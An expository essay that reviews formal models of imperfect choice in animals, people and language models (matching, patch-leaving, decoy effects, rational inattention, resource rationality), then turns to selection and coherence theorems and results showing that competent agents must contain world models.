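Matching is not necessarily a mistake. In this kind of experiment, once food becomes available it stays there until the animal collects it, so even the poorer key is worth an occasional visit. *Matching Behavior as a Tradeoff* describes matching as an optimal or near-optimal strategy under these conditions. But Herrnstein doubted that the pigeons compared the keys at all. He suggested that they pecked each key at a rate proportional to the food it delivered, regardless of the other key, which would produce matching automatically.

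The close match also depended on Herrnstein's usual practice of withholding food for 1.5 seconds after a bird switched keys. When he removed this delay and one key supplied about 66% of the food, two of the birds made only 50% and 56% of their pecks on that key.

Later researchers therefore added two parameters. Poling, Edwards and colleagues (2011), in *The Matching Law*, give the generalised version as

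$$\frac{B_1}{B_2} = c\left(\frac{R_1}{R_2}\right)^{a}$$

The exponent $a$ is the animal's sensitivity to differences in reward, and $c$ is a constant bias towards one side. Setting both to 1 gives the original law. When $a$ is below 1, the animal spends more effort on the poorer option than the law predicts, which psychologists call undermatching.

The generalised law fits many kinds of animals. *Decision making in healthy participants on the Iowa Gambling Task* cites approximate matching in species from fruit flies to humans, and *The active time model of concurrent choice* cites a good fit to pied wagtails foraging in the wild. Poling and colleagues report that the law also describes how basketball players divide their shots between two-pointers and three-pointers. Its bias term can also measure an animal's dislikes. When pecks on one key sometimes produced the sounds of a poultry shed,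 hens shifted towards the other key.

But the parameters vary a good deal. *Within-Session Matching Analyses to Quantify the Effects of Individualized Preferred Interactions* (2026) gives a typical sensitivity of about 0.8 for non-human animals. In *Inferring reward prediction errors in patients with schizophrenia*, healthy people choosing between two decks of cards had a sensitivity of only 0.37. If one option supplies four times as much reward as the other, a perfect matcher chooses it 80% of the time, an animal with a sensitivity of 0.8 about 75%, and a person with one of 0.37 about 63%.

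The law does not hold on some other tasks. Poling and colleagues note that animals making one choice at a time usually end up choosing only the better option. *Large-N Rat Data Enables Phenotyping of Risky Decision-Making* found that the generalised law explained only 39% of the variation among healthy rats on a gambling task, where some rats preferred the riskier options.

Poling and colleagues conclude that the equation can make numerical predictions only for an animal with enough past data, and only under conditions equivalent to those in which the equation was fitted. It summarises behaviour very well but transfers poorly to other animals and conditions.

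### When to leave

A bird searching a bush for insects finds fewer as it depletes the bush, and it must eventually fly to another. The ecologist Eric Charnov worked out in 1976 when it should go. If $g(t)$ is the food gained after $t$ minutes in a patch and $\tau$ is the travel time between patches, the bird's overall rate of intake is

$$\frac{g(t)}{t + \tau}$$

This rate is highest if the bird leaves when its current rate of gain, $g'(t)$, has fallen to the average rate for the whole habitat, including travel time. This result is called the *marginal value theorem*.

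Suppose that $g(t) = 30t/(t+1)$, so the bird finds 15 insects in the first minute, 20 in two minutes and 22.5 in three. If travel takes 4 minutes, it should leave after 2 minutes, when its current rate and its average rate including travel are both 3.33 insects per minute. If travel takes 9 minutes, it should stay for 3. The bird could do this without calculus by leaving whenever food comes in more slowly than usual.

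Stephens (2008) reports that animals from over 60 species, including spiders, wasps, birds and mammals, follow the theorem's qualitative prediction. In one well-known test, Richard Cowie hid mealworms in containers of sawdust, and great tits stayed longer at each container when travel took longer.

In *State dependent behavior and the Marginal Value Theorem*, Nonacs surveyed 26 studies and found that foragers fairly consistently stayed in food patches longer than the theorem predicts. He suspected that the mismatch came from the theorem's assumption that an animal maximises only its rate of energy intake. A bird may also need to avoid starving overnight or meeting a hawk as it moves between bushes.

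An animal that cannot time its departure precisely would also have reason to aim to leave slightly after the best moment. In the example with 4 minutes of travel, leaving a minute early reduces intake to 3.0 insects per minute, while leaving a minute late reduces it only to 3.2.

This explanation does not cover every case. On the same gain curve, staying too long still reduces reward less than leaving too early when travel takes 9 minutes. Yet the rats in *Reward maximization assessed using a sequential patch depletion task* stayed too long when travel delays were short and left too early when they were long. Species can also differ on similar tasks. In *Differential patch-leaving behavior during probabilistic foraging in humans and gerbils*, only the humans stayed too long, even though the experimenters had warned them that searching each patch exhaustively would hurt their results.

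### Decoys

Matching and overstaying might both be good strategies given a goal or limitation that the researcher left out. Decoy effects are harder to reconcile with a fixed utility function. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto described the effect in people in 1982. A shopper chooses between cheap headphones and better, more expensive ones. The experimenter then adds a third pair, the decoy, which costs more than the expensive pair but sounds worse, though still better than the cheap pair. Hardly anyone should buy the decoy, but its presence can make the expensive pair more popular.

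*The Consumer Contextual Decision-Making Model* explains that this violates the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the principle that the relative popularity of two options should not depend on what else is available. Someone who prefers pizza to a hamburger should still prefer pizza after noticing spaghetti on the menu.

The decoy effect is less reliable in humans than its fame suggests. Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin reported in 2014 that it tended to disappear when people saw pictures or tasted the products instead of reading numbers. That same year, Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn found it in only a small minority of their attempts to produce it. A model that always predicted a decoy effect would therefore be wrong about many of the choices people make when shopping.

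Evidence from animals can also be ambiguous. In one experiment, rufous hummingbirds visited artificial flowers that differed in the volume and concentration of their sugar solution:

| Flower | Volume (microlitres) | Sugar | Net energy intake (joules per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 15 | 40% | 81.9 |
| Competitor | 45 | 30% | 92.0 |
| Decoy | 10 | 35% | 59.5 |

Each bird chose the target or competitor at least 150 times without the decoy and at least 150 times with it. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* reports that the decoy significantly increased the birds' preference for the competitor over the target. The decoy was worse than the target in both respects, which usually shifts human preferences towards the target.

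The same paper offers a different explanation, that the decoy made the birds hungrier. The birds chose the decoy about 20% of the time. If a bird otherwise divided its visits evenly, those choices would lower its average intake from roughly 87 to 81 joules per second. A hungrier bird has good reason to prefer the competitor, the flower that supplied energy fastest. Its preferences could then be consistent, if they are allowed to depend on hunger.

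Slime moulds show that a decoy effect does not require a brain. *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell that creeps towards food, and *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* describes experiments in which its preferences among foods of different quality changed when the experimenters added another option. Some ant colonies do not show the effect. A slime mould's choice is not always obvious, however. According to the review *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a slime mould offered 11 diets spread its body over several of them and came close to its ideal mixture of protein and carbohydrate. Someone who counted only the food with the most slime on it would mistake this for a poor choice.

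*Available and unavailable decoys in capuchin monkeys (Sapajus spp.) decision-making* adds starlings, honeybees and dogs to the list of species affected by decoys, and suggests that many animals judge options by comparing them with each other. Newer experiments use "phantom" decoys, which the animal can perceive but not obtain. In *Phantom decoys alter perceived missed opportunity costs and increase risky foraging decisions* (2026), mice changed how they foraged in response to food they could not reach. The researchers think this may be adaptive, because in nature food that is visible but unavailable may signal missed opportunities. *A phantom decoy shifts wild forager decisions in a natural environment* (2026) reports a similar effect in free-ranging animals.

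### Why a noisy maximiser fails

The simplest general theory of imperfect choice is the Boltzmann planner, which keeps the utility function and adds noise. Written out in full, it gives option $a$, with utility $u_a$, the probability

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta u_a}}{\sum_b e^{\beta u_b}}$$

If cake is worth 1 more than salad, the agent chooses cake 73% of the time when its sensitivity $\beta$ is 1 and 95% of the time when $\beta$ is 3. At a sensitivity of 0 it chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches perfect maximisation. The formula is popular partly because one number covers this whole range.

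Now divide the probability of one option by that of another. The sum over all options cancels, leaving

$$\frac{P(a)}{P(b)} = e^{\beta(u_a - u_b)}$$

Under the softmax rule, the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options doesn't depend on a third. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and two options have utilities of 1 and 0, so their probabilities are 73% and 27%. Adding a third option with a utility of 0 changes the probabilities to 58%, 21% and 21%, but the first option is still 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as the second.

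A decoy effect contradicts this. Suppose shoppers split evenly between the two pairs of headphones, but when the decoy is added, 58% choose the expensive pair, 40% the cheap pair and 2% the decoy. With fixed utilities, the formula implies that the first two pairs stay equally popular, at 49% each if 2% choose the decoy. Changing $\beta$ can't account for the difference, because equal utilities give equal probabilities at any sensitivity.

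The formula fails in more ordinary cases too. The economist Gerard Debreu raised the problem of similar options in his 1960 review of the book in which R. Duncan Luce set out the constant-ratio rule. Suppose commuters divide evenly between a train and a red bus, and the company adds an identical blue bus. The rule implies that a third will now take each vehicle. In reality, the two buses would probably split the original bus passengers, and half the commuters would still take the train.

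A random utility model, like the one that fitted the capuchins' purchases, can explain the bus choices by assuming that each commuter ranks the train either above both buses or below both, and that bus riders do not care about colour. It cannot explain the headphone choices, because anyone who ranks the expensive pair first of three that day must also rank it first of the original two. Adding an option can therefore never increase another option's share if the mix of rankings stays the same, so the imaginary rise from 50% to 58% would refute every random utility model with a fixed mix.

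### A price on information

The Boltzmann formula treats errors as noise. *Information-theoretic bounded rationality* gives a reason for them. The agent begins with default probabilities $p_0(a)$, which describe what it would do without thinking, and pays to depart from them. It chooses the probabilities $p(a)$ that maximise

$$\sum_a p(a)\,u(a) - \frac{1}{\beta} \sum_a p(a) \ln \frac{p(a)}{p_0(a)}$$

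The second sum measures how far the agent has moved from its default, and $1/\beta$ sets the penalty for moving. The best solution is $p(a) \propto p_0(a)\,e^{\beta u(a)}$. If the default gives all options equal probability, this is the Boltzmann formula.

With two options worth 1 and 0, an even default and $\beta = 1$, an agent that always takes the better option gets 1 minus a penalty of 0.69 for deliberation, a net of 0.31. One that doesn't think gets 0.5 with no penalty. An agent that takes the better option 73% of the time gets 0.73 minus a penalty of 0.11, a net of 0.62. This is the highest net value possible, so choosing the worse option 27% of the time is not an error once deliberation is counted.

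*Rational inattention*, a theory from economics, extends this to an agent that faces different situations and must work out which one it is in. *Divergence-based Safety Measure for Large Language Models via Rational Inattention* (2026) describes people as observing the world through a lens that they can sharpen at a cost. The cost depends on *mutual information*, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. In a common version, the two variables are the agent's action and its situation. Their mutual information is zero if the agent always does the same thing, and 1 bit if its action always reveals which of two equally common situations it is in.

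The default is no longer an assumption here. The best one is the agent's own average behaviour, so the choice rule becomes

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto P(a)\,e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected reward for action $a$ in situation $s$, and $P(a)$ is how often the agent takes $a$ overall. A new option can alter $P(a)$, so the ratio between two old options need not stay constant.

The basic version of this model does not explain decoy effects. Suppose the agent knows that the decoy is worse than the target in every situation. Whenever it would choose the decoy, it could gain utility by choosing the target instead. Merging two actions into one never increases the mutual information, so its information penalty would not rise. The best policy therefore never includes the decoy, and the agent behaves as if the decoy were absent. To get a decoy effect, the theorist must add something, such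 as uncertainty about whether the decoy is worse, or a belief that the menu contains clues about quality.

The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths (2020) state a more general idea in *Resource-rational analysis*. *Resource rationality* is the hypothesis that people make the best use of limited time, memory and computation. If $h$ is a mental procedure, such as a rule of thumb or a long calculation, the mind should use

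$$h^* = \arg\max_h \big(\mathbb{E}[\text{utility of the result of } h] - \mathbb{E}[\text{cost of } h]\big)$$

The agent maximises utility only over procedures that its mind can run. A researcher first states the problem that a mental ability solves, then specifies the available procedures and their costs, finds the best procedure and compares its predictions with behaviour. If they disagree, the researcher revises the assumptions and tries again. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes the approach as placing cognitive costs inside the agent's utility function. Rational inattention is the special case in which the cost depends only on information.

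### Deriving a habit

People tend to favour actions they take often, even in situations that call for something else. A model that penalises the use of information predicts this habit in a simple memory task. Suppose three pictures appear equally often, and a player earns a point for pressing the left key after the first or second picture and the right key after the third.

1. *Start with plain noise.* A Boltzmann player with $\beta = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$ weights the correct key 4 to 1. It is right 80% of the time for every picture, and its mutual information is about 0.25 bits.
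2. *Charge for information.* The rule above also multiplies each key's weight by how often the player uses that key. Left is correct for two pictures out of three, so it gets a head start.
3. *Find the balance.* The head start makes the player press left more, which increases the head start. The process settles when the player presses left 7/9 of the time, or 78%.
4. *Check each picture.* After the first two pictures, the odds for left are $4 \times \tfrac{7}{9}$ to $\tfrac{2}{9}$, or 14 to 1, so the player is right 93% of the time. After the third, the odds for right are $4 \times \tfrac{2}{9}$ to $\tfrac{7}{9}$, or 8 to 7, so it is right only 53% of the time.

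The player still averages 80% over the three pictures, but concentrating its errors on the rarer key has cut the mutual information by about a fifth, to about 0.20 bits. If information becomes difficult enough to process that $\beta$ falls to 0.69, the player should ignore the pictures and always press left.

In *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, Lai and Gershman (2024) found this bias in people across a set of tasks. It was stronger when several situations called for the same action, as in the example, and when people had more to remember. Plain Boltzmann noise would not produce this bias, because a Boltzmann player makes errors at the same rate whichever key is correct.

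*Policy complexity suppresses dopamine responses* fits the same formula to mice that turned a wheel to report which side of a screen had a striped pattern. One equation therefore describes two species with refitted parameters, as a generic model should, although the mouse version also needed an allowance for the animals' uncertainty about what they had seen. *Rational inattention in mice*, by Grujic, Brus and colleagues, applies the economic theory to mice as well.

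### Can a cost explain anything?

A critic can reply that an unrestricted cost function can explain any behaviour. Any policy becomes resource-rational if the function assigns zero to it and a very large value to every other policy. This works like the trick reward function, except that the cost function encodes the policy, so the ambiguity between planners and rewards returns.

This problem arises in practice with undermatching. The abstract of *Policy compression* attributes undermatching to animals limiting the information they use to tell situations apart, which makes them respond too weakly to differences in reward. *Deviation from the matching law reflects an optimal strategy* (Iigaya, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2019) attributes it to learning over several timescales at once, which is useful when rewards may change. The animal is behaving optimally under both accounts, and we cannot tell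 which is right from a sensitivity of 0.8 alone.

Defenders answer that researchers can measure costs separately from the choices those costs are meant to explain, or keep the same cost across tasks. Liu, Gershman and Bari (2025), in *Quantifying the Cost of Context Sensitivity in Decision-Making*, did some of both. Their participants learned which key to press for each of several images. In the first three experiments, the best key usually had a 75% chance of being rewarded and the others a 25% chance.

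Liu and colleagues first distinguished the time a careful answer takes from the mental effort it requires. Suppose a careful answer takes 1 second and earns 0.75 points on average, while a random guess among four keys takes 0.3 seconds and earns 0.375. If the next image appears immediately, guessing earns 1.25 points per second and answering carefully earns 0.75. With a 2-second wait between images, answering carefully earns 0.25 points per second and guessing earns only 0.16. People should therefore distinguish more carefully between images when the waits are longer, and the participants did. They also did so when there were more images to learn or more money at stake. The researchers had registered all these predictions in advance.

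They also estimated the time cost from people's response times, so it could not be adjusted to fit their choices. Even after allowing for time, participants distinguished less between images than they should have. Liu and colleagues then compared three accounts of the remaining mental cost: no cost, a cost proportional to mutual information (as in standard rational inattention), and a cost with an added squared term, which could make each extra bit more costly than the last. The scores below measure how well each account predicted data that weren't used to fit it, and higher is better.

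| Experiment | What varied | No mental cost | Proportional cost | Cost with squared term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Waits of 0, 0.5 or 2 seconds | −403.7 | 133.9 | 161.8 |
| 2 | 2, 4 or 6 images | −417.6 | −141.6 | −104.8 |
| 3 | 2, 6 or 7 images | −862.0 | −256.3 | −222.4 |
| 4 | Size of the reward | −520.4 | −276.1 | −149.3 |

The same form fit best every time, which supports the defenders' case. But the cost modelling was not in the registered plan. Each experiment also used different people, so nobody tested whether a person's cost curve from one task predicts their choices in another.

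The fourth experiment also required an adjustment to the model. In its low-reward condition, the larger payment was 0.025 cents, compared with 0.024 cents for a wrong answer. Participants' possible earnings all fell within a range of less than 1 cent, so an agent for whom attention took any appreciable effort should have ignored the images. People attended to them anyway. Liu and colleagues explained this by supposing that people enjoy being right. They set the subjective value of a correct answer to 75% of its value in the high-reward condition, or about 1.9 cents, which is 75 times the actual payment. They call the assumption ad hoc. It is plausible, but critics complain about this kind of freedom in choosing assumptions.

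A stricter test would fit the model to one person's choices on the picture task and then, without refitting, predict how the same person shops or forages. One reason to expect difficulty is a paper by Devine and colleagues (2025), cited by Liu and colleagues, whose title reports "no evidence for a generalized construct of cognitive effort avoidance". If people have no general level of aversion to mental effort, the parameters will need refitting for each task as well as each person. Other researchers use machine learning to search for the choice rule itself, so they don't have to pick the penalties by hand, but the rule they find may still not transfer to other tasks.

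### Do language models share the biases?

A language model is a Boltzmann chooser in one trivial sense, because it generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and normally uses the same exponential formula to convert each possible token's score into a probability. But the scores depend on everything in the prompt. Adding a decoy to a list of products changes the prompt and may change every score, so the ratio between the other products' probabilities need not stay constant. *Divergence-based Safety Measure for Large Language Models via Rational Inattention* draws a mathematical connection between rational inattention and the attention mechanism inside these models. A shared formula is a reason to test whether the theory predicts these models' choices, but not evidence that it does.

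The shopping choices of large language models resemble people's in some ways. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) asked models to choose between premium and ordinary products after cues that suggested either pleasure or practicality. Every model chose the premium product more often after the pleasure cues, as people do, but the sizes of the effects were less similar to those in people. Describing the purchase as a special treat rather than a normal purchase raised the rate of premium choices by 248%. Paying with a gift card rather than a current account raised it by only 36%, although similar changes have substantial effects on people. Without any cue, the models already favoured premium products, and most of the difference came from practical cues reducing that preference. A descriptive model fitted to human shoppers could therefore predict the direction of each effect but not which cue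 matters most.

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) tested 17 models in more than 80,000 shopping trials and found them more susceptible than people to every influence it measured. A higher rating raised a product's chance of selection by 30 to 80 percentage points in 14 of the models. The effect was about 20 points in GPT-4o Mini, which was still more than four times the effect in people. Thirteen models also significantly preferred cheaper products.

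Only some of this is bias. A shopper who reliably picks the better-rated of two similar products has a high $\beta$, and a utility model describes that shopper better than it describes a distracted human. Persuasive nudges and list order are different, because they change choices without changing the product. List order affected Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4.1 Nano so strongly that ratings could not overcome it. Newer models have since replaced these, and the numbers may not hold for them.

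Researchers have begun to test language models for decoy effects. *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation* (2025) compares a model's choice between two options with its choice after an irrelevant third appears. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) applies a similar test to Jev, a commercial decision system, using a preregistered analysis. Preregistration is especially useful here because the effect in humans has often failed to replicate.

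Even if a language model's biases matched human biases perfectly, their causes could differ. A person may favour a familiar key because remembering the exceptions takes effort. A language model may reproduce the same pattern because people's choices fill its training data, whether or not it faces a comparable burden. The two explanations predict different responses when that burden changes. Liu and colleagues varied the burden on people by changing waits, images and payments. For a language model, an experimenter can vary how many tokens of reasoning it may write before answering, and can count them exactly, which nobody can do with human thought. *Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026) treats extra reasoning as an adaptive use of limited resources.

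If a bias shrinks steadily as a system is allowed more reasoning, that supports a cost-based model, but imitation is the better explanation if the bias stays the same however long the system reasons. Tak and colleagues found that more reasoning brought language models closer to maximising expected utility, which favours the cost-based model, at least for choices about risk.

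## Do successful agents have to share an internal structure?

The models so far are equations fitted to behaviour. In *Selection Theorems* (2021), John Wentworth proposes starting instead from the process that produced the agent. Natural selection, neural network training and competition between firms all keep some designs and discard others. If only designs with certain parts can succeed, we know something about a new organism or machine before observing its behaviour. A *selection theorem* is a result about which kinds of agent such a process will favour in a broad class of environments.

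Wentworth wants these theorems to establish what form an agent's goals and world model take, what information passes between them, and how they correspond to the agent's cells or circuits. A goal might be a utility function, for example, or something that no single utility function can represent. He suggests using biological regularities as a source of ideas for theorems. For instance, organisms that stay in one place don't usually develop brains, and a theorist could try to prove something similar about agents in general.

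### Money pumps

Suppose a trader prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea, and will pay a penny to swap any drink for one he prefers. He starts with tea and pays to swap it for juice, then the juice for coffee, then the coffee for tea. He has tea again, but he is three pence poorer. Economists call this a *money pump*. The trader's strategy is *dominated*, because refusing every swap would have left him with the same drink and more money.

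Coherence theorems generalise the example. In the standard setting, an agent faces a series of bets and cares only about their outcomes. If its strategy is not dominated, its choices match those of some agent that maximises expected utility and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. This result becomes a selection theorem once we add a process that eliminates agents that waste resources. A coherence theorem gives a reason to expect consistent choices, while tests based on GARP can only check whether a subject's choices are consistent.

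The alignment researcher Rohin Shah objected, in the comments under Wentworth's post, that coherence arguments need a further assumption, such as the existence of a resource like money that the agent does not value for its own sake. If the trader enjoys swapping drinks, he has bought three pleasant swaps for three pence and lost nothing. As with the trick reward function, behaviour can count as a loss only if something limits what the agent may care about.

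In a review of the same post, DragonGod objected that the theorems assume preferences that are fixed, complete, and independent of how the agent reached its situation. Preferences are complete if any two options are either ranked or exactly tied. Real preferences may be incomplete. Someone might have no preference between a job in Rome and a job in Paris, and still have none if the Paris job pays 100 euros more. Rome cannot tie with both Paris jobs if one is better than the other. This person might swap the better-paid Paris job for Rome, then Rome for the worse-paid Paris job, and end up 100 euros worse off. They can prevent this loss by never taking an option worse than one they have already given up. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has used a rule of this kind to argue that agents can avoid dominated strategies without complete preferences.

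Wentworth accepts much of this. He says the existing theorems fail for real agents, especially people, mainly because of major problems in their hidden assumptions. One such assumption is that the agent has no internal state, so the theorems don't cover Thornley's rule, which needs memory. Wentworth argues that if the agent does have internal state, selection favours something like a committee of utility functions. He takes the failures as a reason to look for better theorems. This is a reasonable reply, but it means the best-known theorems do not yet establish that evolution or training will produce a utility maximiser.

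The Kelly criterion, which Wentworth also counts as a selection theorem, has narrower assumptions and a more specific conclusion. Suppose a gambler has a 60% chance of winning each of a long series of even-money bets. Staking everything each time gives the highest expected wealth, but the chance of surviving ten bets is only 0.6%. Staking half shrinks the gambler's wealth by about 3% per bet in the long run. Staking a fifth makes it grow by about 2% per bet, the fastest possible rate, and also maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. If wealth determines who stays in the market, gamblers who bet this way will eventually hold most of the money, whatever they think they are maximising.

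None of these results concerns the agent's internal structure. The gambler may calculate logarithms or may have a habit of staking a fifth. Theorems about world models are attempts to establish something about that structure.

### Does every good regulator contain a model?

In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby claimed in the title of a paper that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system." A regulator is anything that keeps something else in a desired condition, as a thermostat does with a room. According to *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025), Conant and Ashby counted a regulator as a model if it behaved like a simplified version of the system it regulated. Their theorem covers only regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex", so it does not prove the claim about every good regulator.

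The theorem is also weak where it applies. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that it shows only that, under strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must respond to each state with a fixed action. Conant and Ashby then treated this rule as the model. But the rule could prescribe the same action in every state, as with a heater that is always on, which does not represent anything about the room.

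Wentworth's repair separates the time when the agent learns from the time when it acts. For example, a forecaster studies the morning sky and writes a note. In the afternoon, a colleague who has seen only the note learns which bet on rain is available and decides whether to take it. If every bet is at even odds, the note need only record whether rain is more likely than not. If the odds can vary, the note must distinguish a 60% chance from a 70% chance, because some bets are worth taking at 70% but not at 60%. By Wentworth's theorem, when the later tasks vary enough, the smallest memory that still permits the best choice in all of them holds exactly the probabilities that Bayes' rule would give. Such a memory does count as a model of the world, but the result applies only to an agent that performs perfectly and stores nothing unnecessary.

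Virgo and colleagues drop those requirements and weaken the meaning of "model". An observer first chooses which conditions are good, such as a room temperature between 19 and 25 degrees. The thermostat is a good regulator if there is a set of good combined thermostat and room states that the pair never leaves once inside. For each thermostat state, the observer can list the room states paired with it in this set and treat them as the ones the thermostat "believes" are possible. If the "heating" state is paired only with temperatures below 22 degrees, the observer can say the thermostat believes the room is below 22. These beliefs change as the thermostat receives new readings, and they remain true as long as regulation works.

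This version covers every good regulator in a deterministic, discrete-time setting. It also covers an organism that regulates its own body, and the attributed model is still a model of the environment. But the model may be trivial. If leaving a heater always on is enough to regulate a room, the only belief attributed to the heater is that the room's temperature is somewhere in the acceptable range. This is how Virgo and colleagues account for the many simple robots that do their jobs with apparently no model at all. They also emphasise that a different observer could choose different good conditions and attribute different beliefs. Their theorem gives biologists and engineers a common way to describe regulators, but it does not specify a regulator's internal structure.

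### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues start from a more demanding kind of success, which is competence at many different goals. They define a world model as an estimate of the environment's transition probabilities. $P_{ss'}(a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. Their theorem makes the following assumptions about the environment:

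- It has a finite number of states, and the agent has at least two actions.
- The next state depends only on the current state and action, with probabilities that never change.
- The agent can get from any state to any other with some sequence of actions.
- The agent always sees the current state.

The agent receives a goal and chooses actions. The simplest goals are to reach a state or take an action, whether now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals are sequences of these simple goals, and can include alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot's goal might be either to complete a series of repairs or to find an engineer and raise the alarm. The *depth* of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

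The agent need not be perfect. Its probability of achieving each goal up to depth $n$ must be at least

$$(1-\delta) \times \text{the best achievable probability}$$

where $\delta$ is its maximum failure rate relative to an ideal agent. With $\delta = 0.1$, an agent must succeed at least 72% of the time where 80% is possible. This condition, called a regret bound, says nothing about how the agent works or whether it has consistent preferences.

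Richens and colleagues then recover the probabilities by giving the agent awkward choices. Suppose a robot can push a sticky door, which opens on 70% of pushes, and the researchers want to learn this number from the robot's behaviour. They give it a goal with two alternatives. It can raise its left arm and then open the door at most $r$ times in ten pushes, or raise its right arm and then open the door more than $r$ times. The robot commits itself with its first movement, and after that the door decides. The best chances are as follows:

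| $r$ | At most $r$ openings | More than $r$ openings | Better arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Left |

A perfect robot switches arms between $r = 6$ and $r = 7$. Researchers who see only this switch can infer that between about 65% and 74% of pushes open the door. With 100 pushes instead of ten, the range would be about one percentage point wide. A less competent robot may choose the wrong arm when the two chances are close, so the researchers can infer only a wider range. They can reconstruct the whole set of transition probabilities by repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome.

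The theorem guarantees an estimate $\hat P_{ss'}(a)$ with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\,(1-P_{ss'}(a))}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For the 70% door, the error bound is about 0.07 for an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ and goals of depth 100. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the ideal one must still have an accurate model if its goals are deep enough. At a depth of 10,000, its error is at most 0.02. But for an event that happens once in a thousand attempts, the bound for $\delta = 0.1$ and depth 100 is about 0.005, almost five times the true probability. A very capable agent could therefore know nothing about some rare accidents.

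Agents that look only one step ahead do not need a world model. To open a door at the next step, a robot only needs to know which action is most likely to open it. That action is the same whether it works 51% or 99% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect performance on such goals places no useful limit on the transition probabilities. A selection process that rewards only immediate results therefore need not produce a world model. An animal that does well by moving toward whatever smells best may not need one.

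This result is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem that a policy does not reveal what an agent wants, because Richens and colleagues set the goals and assume that the agent is competent at them. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a world model, and inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the goal from a policy and a world model. Richens and colleagues add the remaining case, inferring the world model from the goals and the policy. Nobody can use their method in the same way on a wild rat, because a rat does not accept arbitrary goals.

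They also tested a version of the method on an agent in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agent failed completely on some goals at every depth, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about it. They still recovered the environment's transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agent became able to handle longer goals. Good average performance may therefore be enough for the method to work, though one small artificial environment is limited evidence.

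### Causes

An earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), is about changes in the environment rather than the goal. As Richens and colleagues summarise it, an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of such changes must have learned a causal model, or a model of what causes what.

Adapting to new environments requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals. Suppose a lamp and a fan always come on together when someone presses a switch. An agent in that room can plan perfectly without knowing whether the current reaches the fan through the lamp. If someone removes the lamp, the agent needs to know this to predict whether the fan will still work. Kenton and colleagues test for agency by checking for this kind of adaptation, so systems that pass across many changes may need a causal model as well.

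An agent can plan perfectly and still be unable to answer some causal questions. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) gives an example that can be pictured as a light with two buttons, each of which turns the light on half the time. In one version, a hidden coin toss decides whether the light comes on, whichever button is pressed. In the other, the coin toss decides which button works. If someone presses the left button and the light comes on, the right button would also have worked in the first version but not in the second. The chances of success are the same in both versions, so an agent can choose perfectly without knowing which one it is in.

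### How much competence is needed?

Few real agents are equally good at everything. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that if an agent acts only on the current state and its goal, and is not optimal, then for any fixed standard there is a goal long enough that the agent will fall below it. Small errors compound, so an agent that does each step 99% as well as possible will do 100 such steps only 37% as well as possible.

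They therefore examine one transition at a time. An assistant that shops online may need an accurate model of the login page and no model of most other pages. For the 70% door, with $\delta = 0.1$ and depth 100, their bound on the error is about 0.03 instead of 0.07, and the agent has to be competent only at goals that test the door. But their certification procedure needs the true probability as an input, so it can show only that an agent understands a part of its environment that is already known.

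Other extensions cover agents that act partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that such agents also reveal the transition probabilities if $\delta$ is below one half. The limit is needed because a robot that tosses a coin to choose an arm always achieves at least half the best possible chance, yet its choices reveal nothing about those probabilities. The paper also needs far fewer goals, because it is enough to offer a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures, without counting successes in between.

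Cifuentes's theorem holds even when the agent cannot see the state of the world, because the agent's goals still refer to the true state. A blindfolded robot could not tell whether the door had opened, but to raise the right arm it would still need to know how often the door opens. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent in a world where everything looked the same would not need to know the probabilities.

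Nayebi deals with hidden states by having the agent bet on what it will observe, and requires only good average performance. Suppose an agent bets at even odds on an event with an 80% chance. Betting the wrong way reduces its chance of winning from 80% to 20%, a relative loss of 75%. If its average relative loss on such bets is at most 5%, it can bet the wrong way no more than about 7% of the time. On an event with a 51% chance, always betting the wrong way leads to a relative loss of only 4%, so good performance shows very little about which way the agent bets.

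Even-odds bets show only which outcome the agent treats as more likely. Nayebi proves that two environments can have different probabilities but the same correct answer to every such bet. Researchers can recover the probabilities by asking the agent to compare the event with lotteries with many different odds.

The same reasoning shows when an agent must have memory. Suppose a rat reaches a junction where food is usually on the left if a light flashed earlier and on the right if it did not. The junction looks the same either way, so a rat that reliably finds the food must carry some trace of the flash. The trace could be a memory in the usual sense or just a tendency to lean left.

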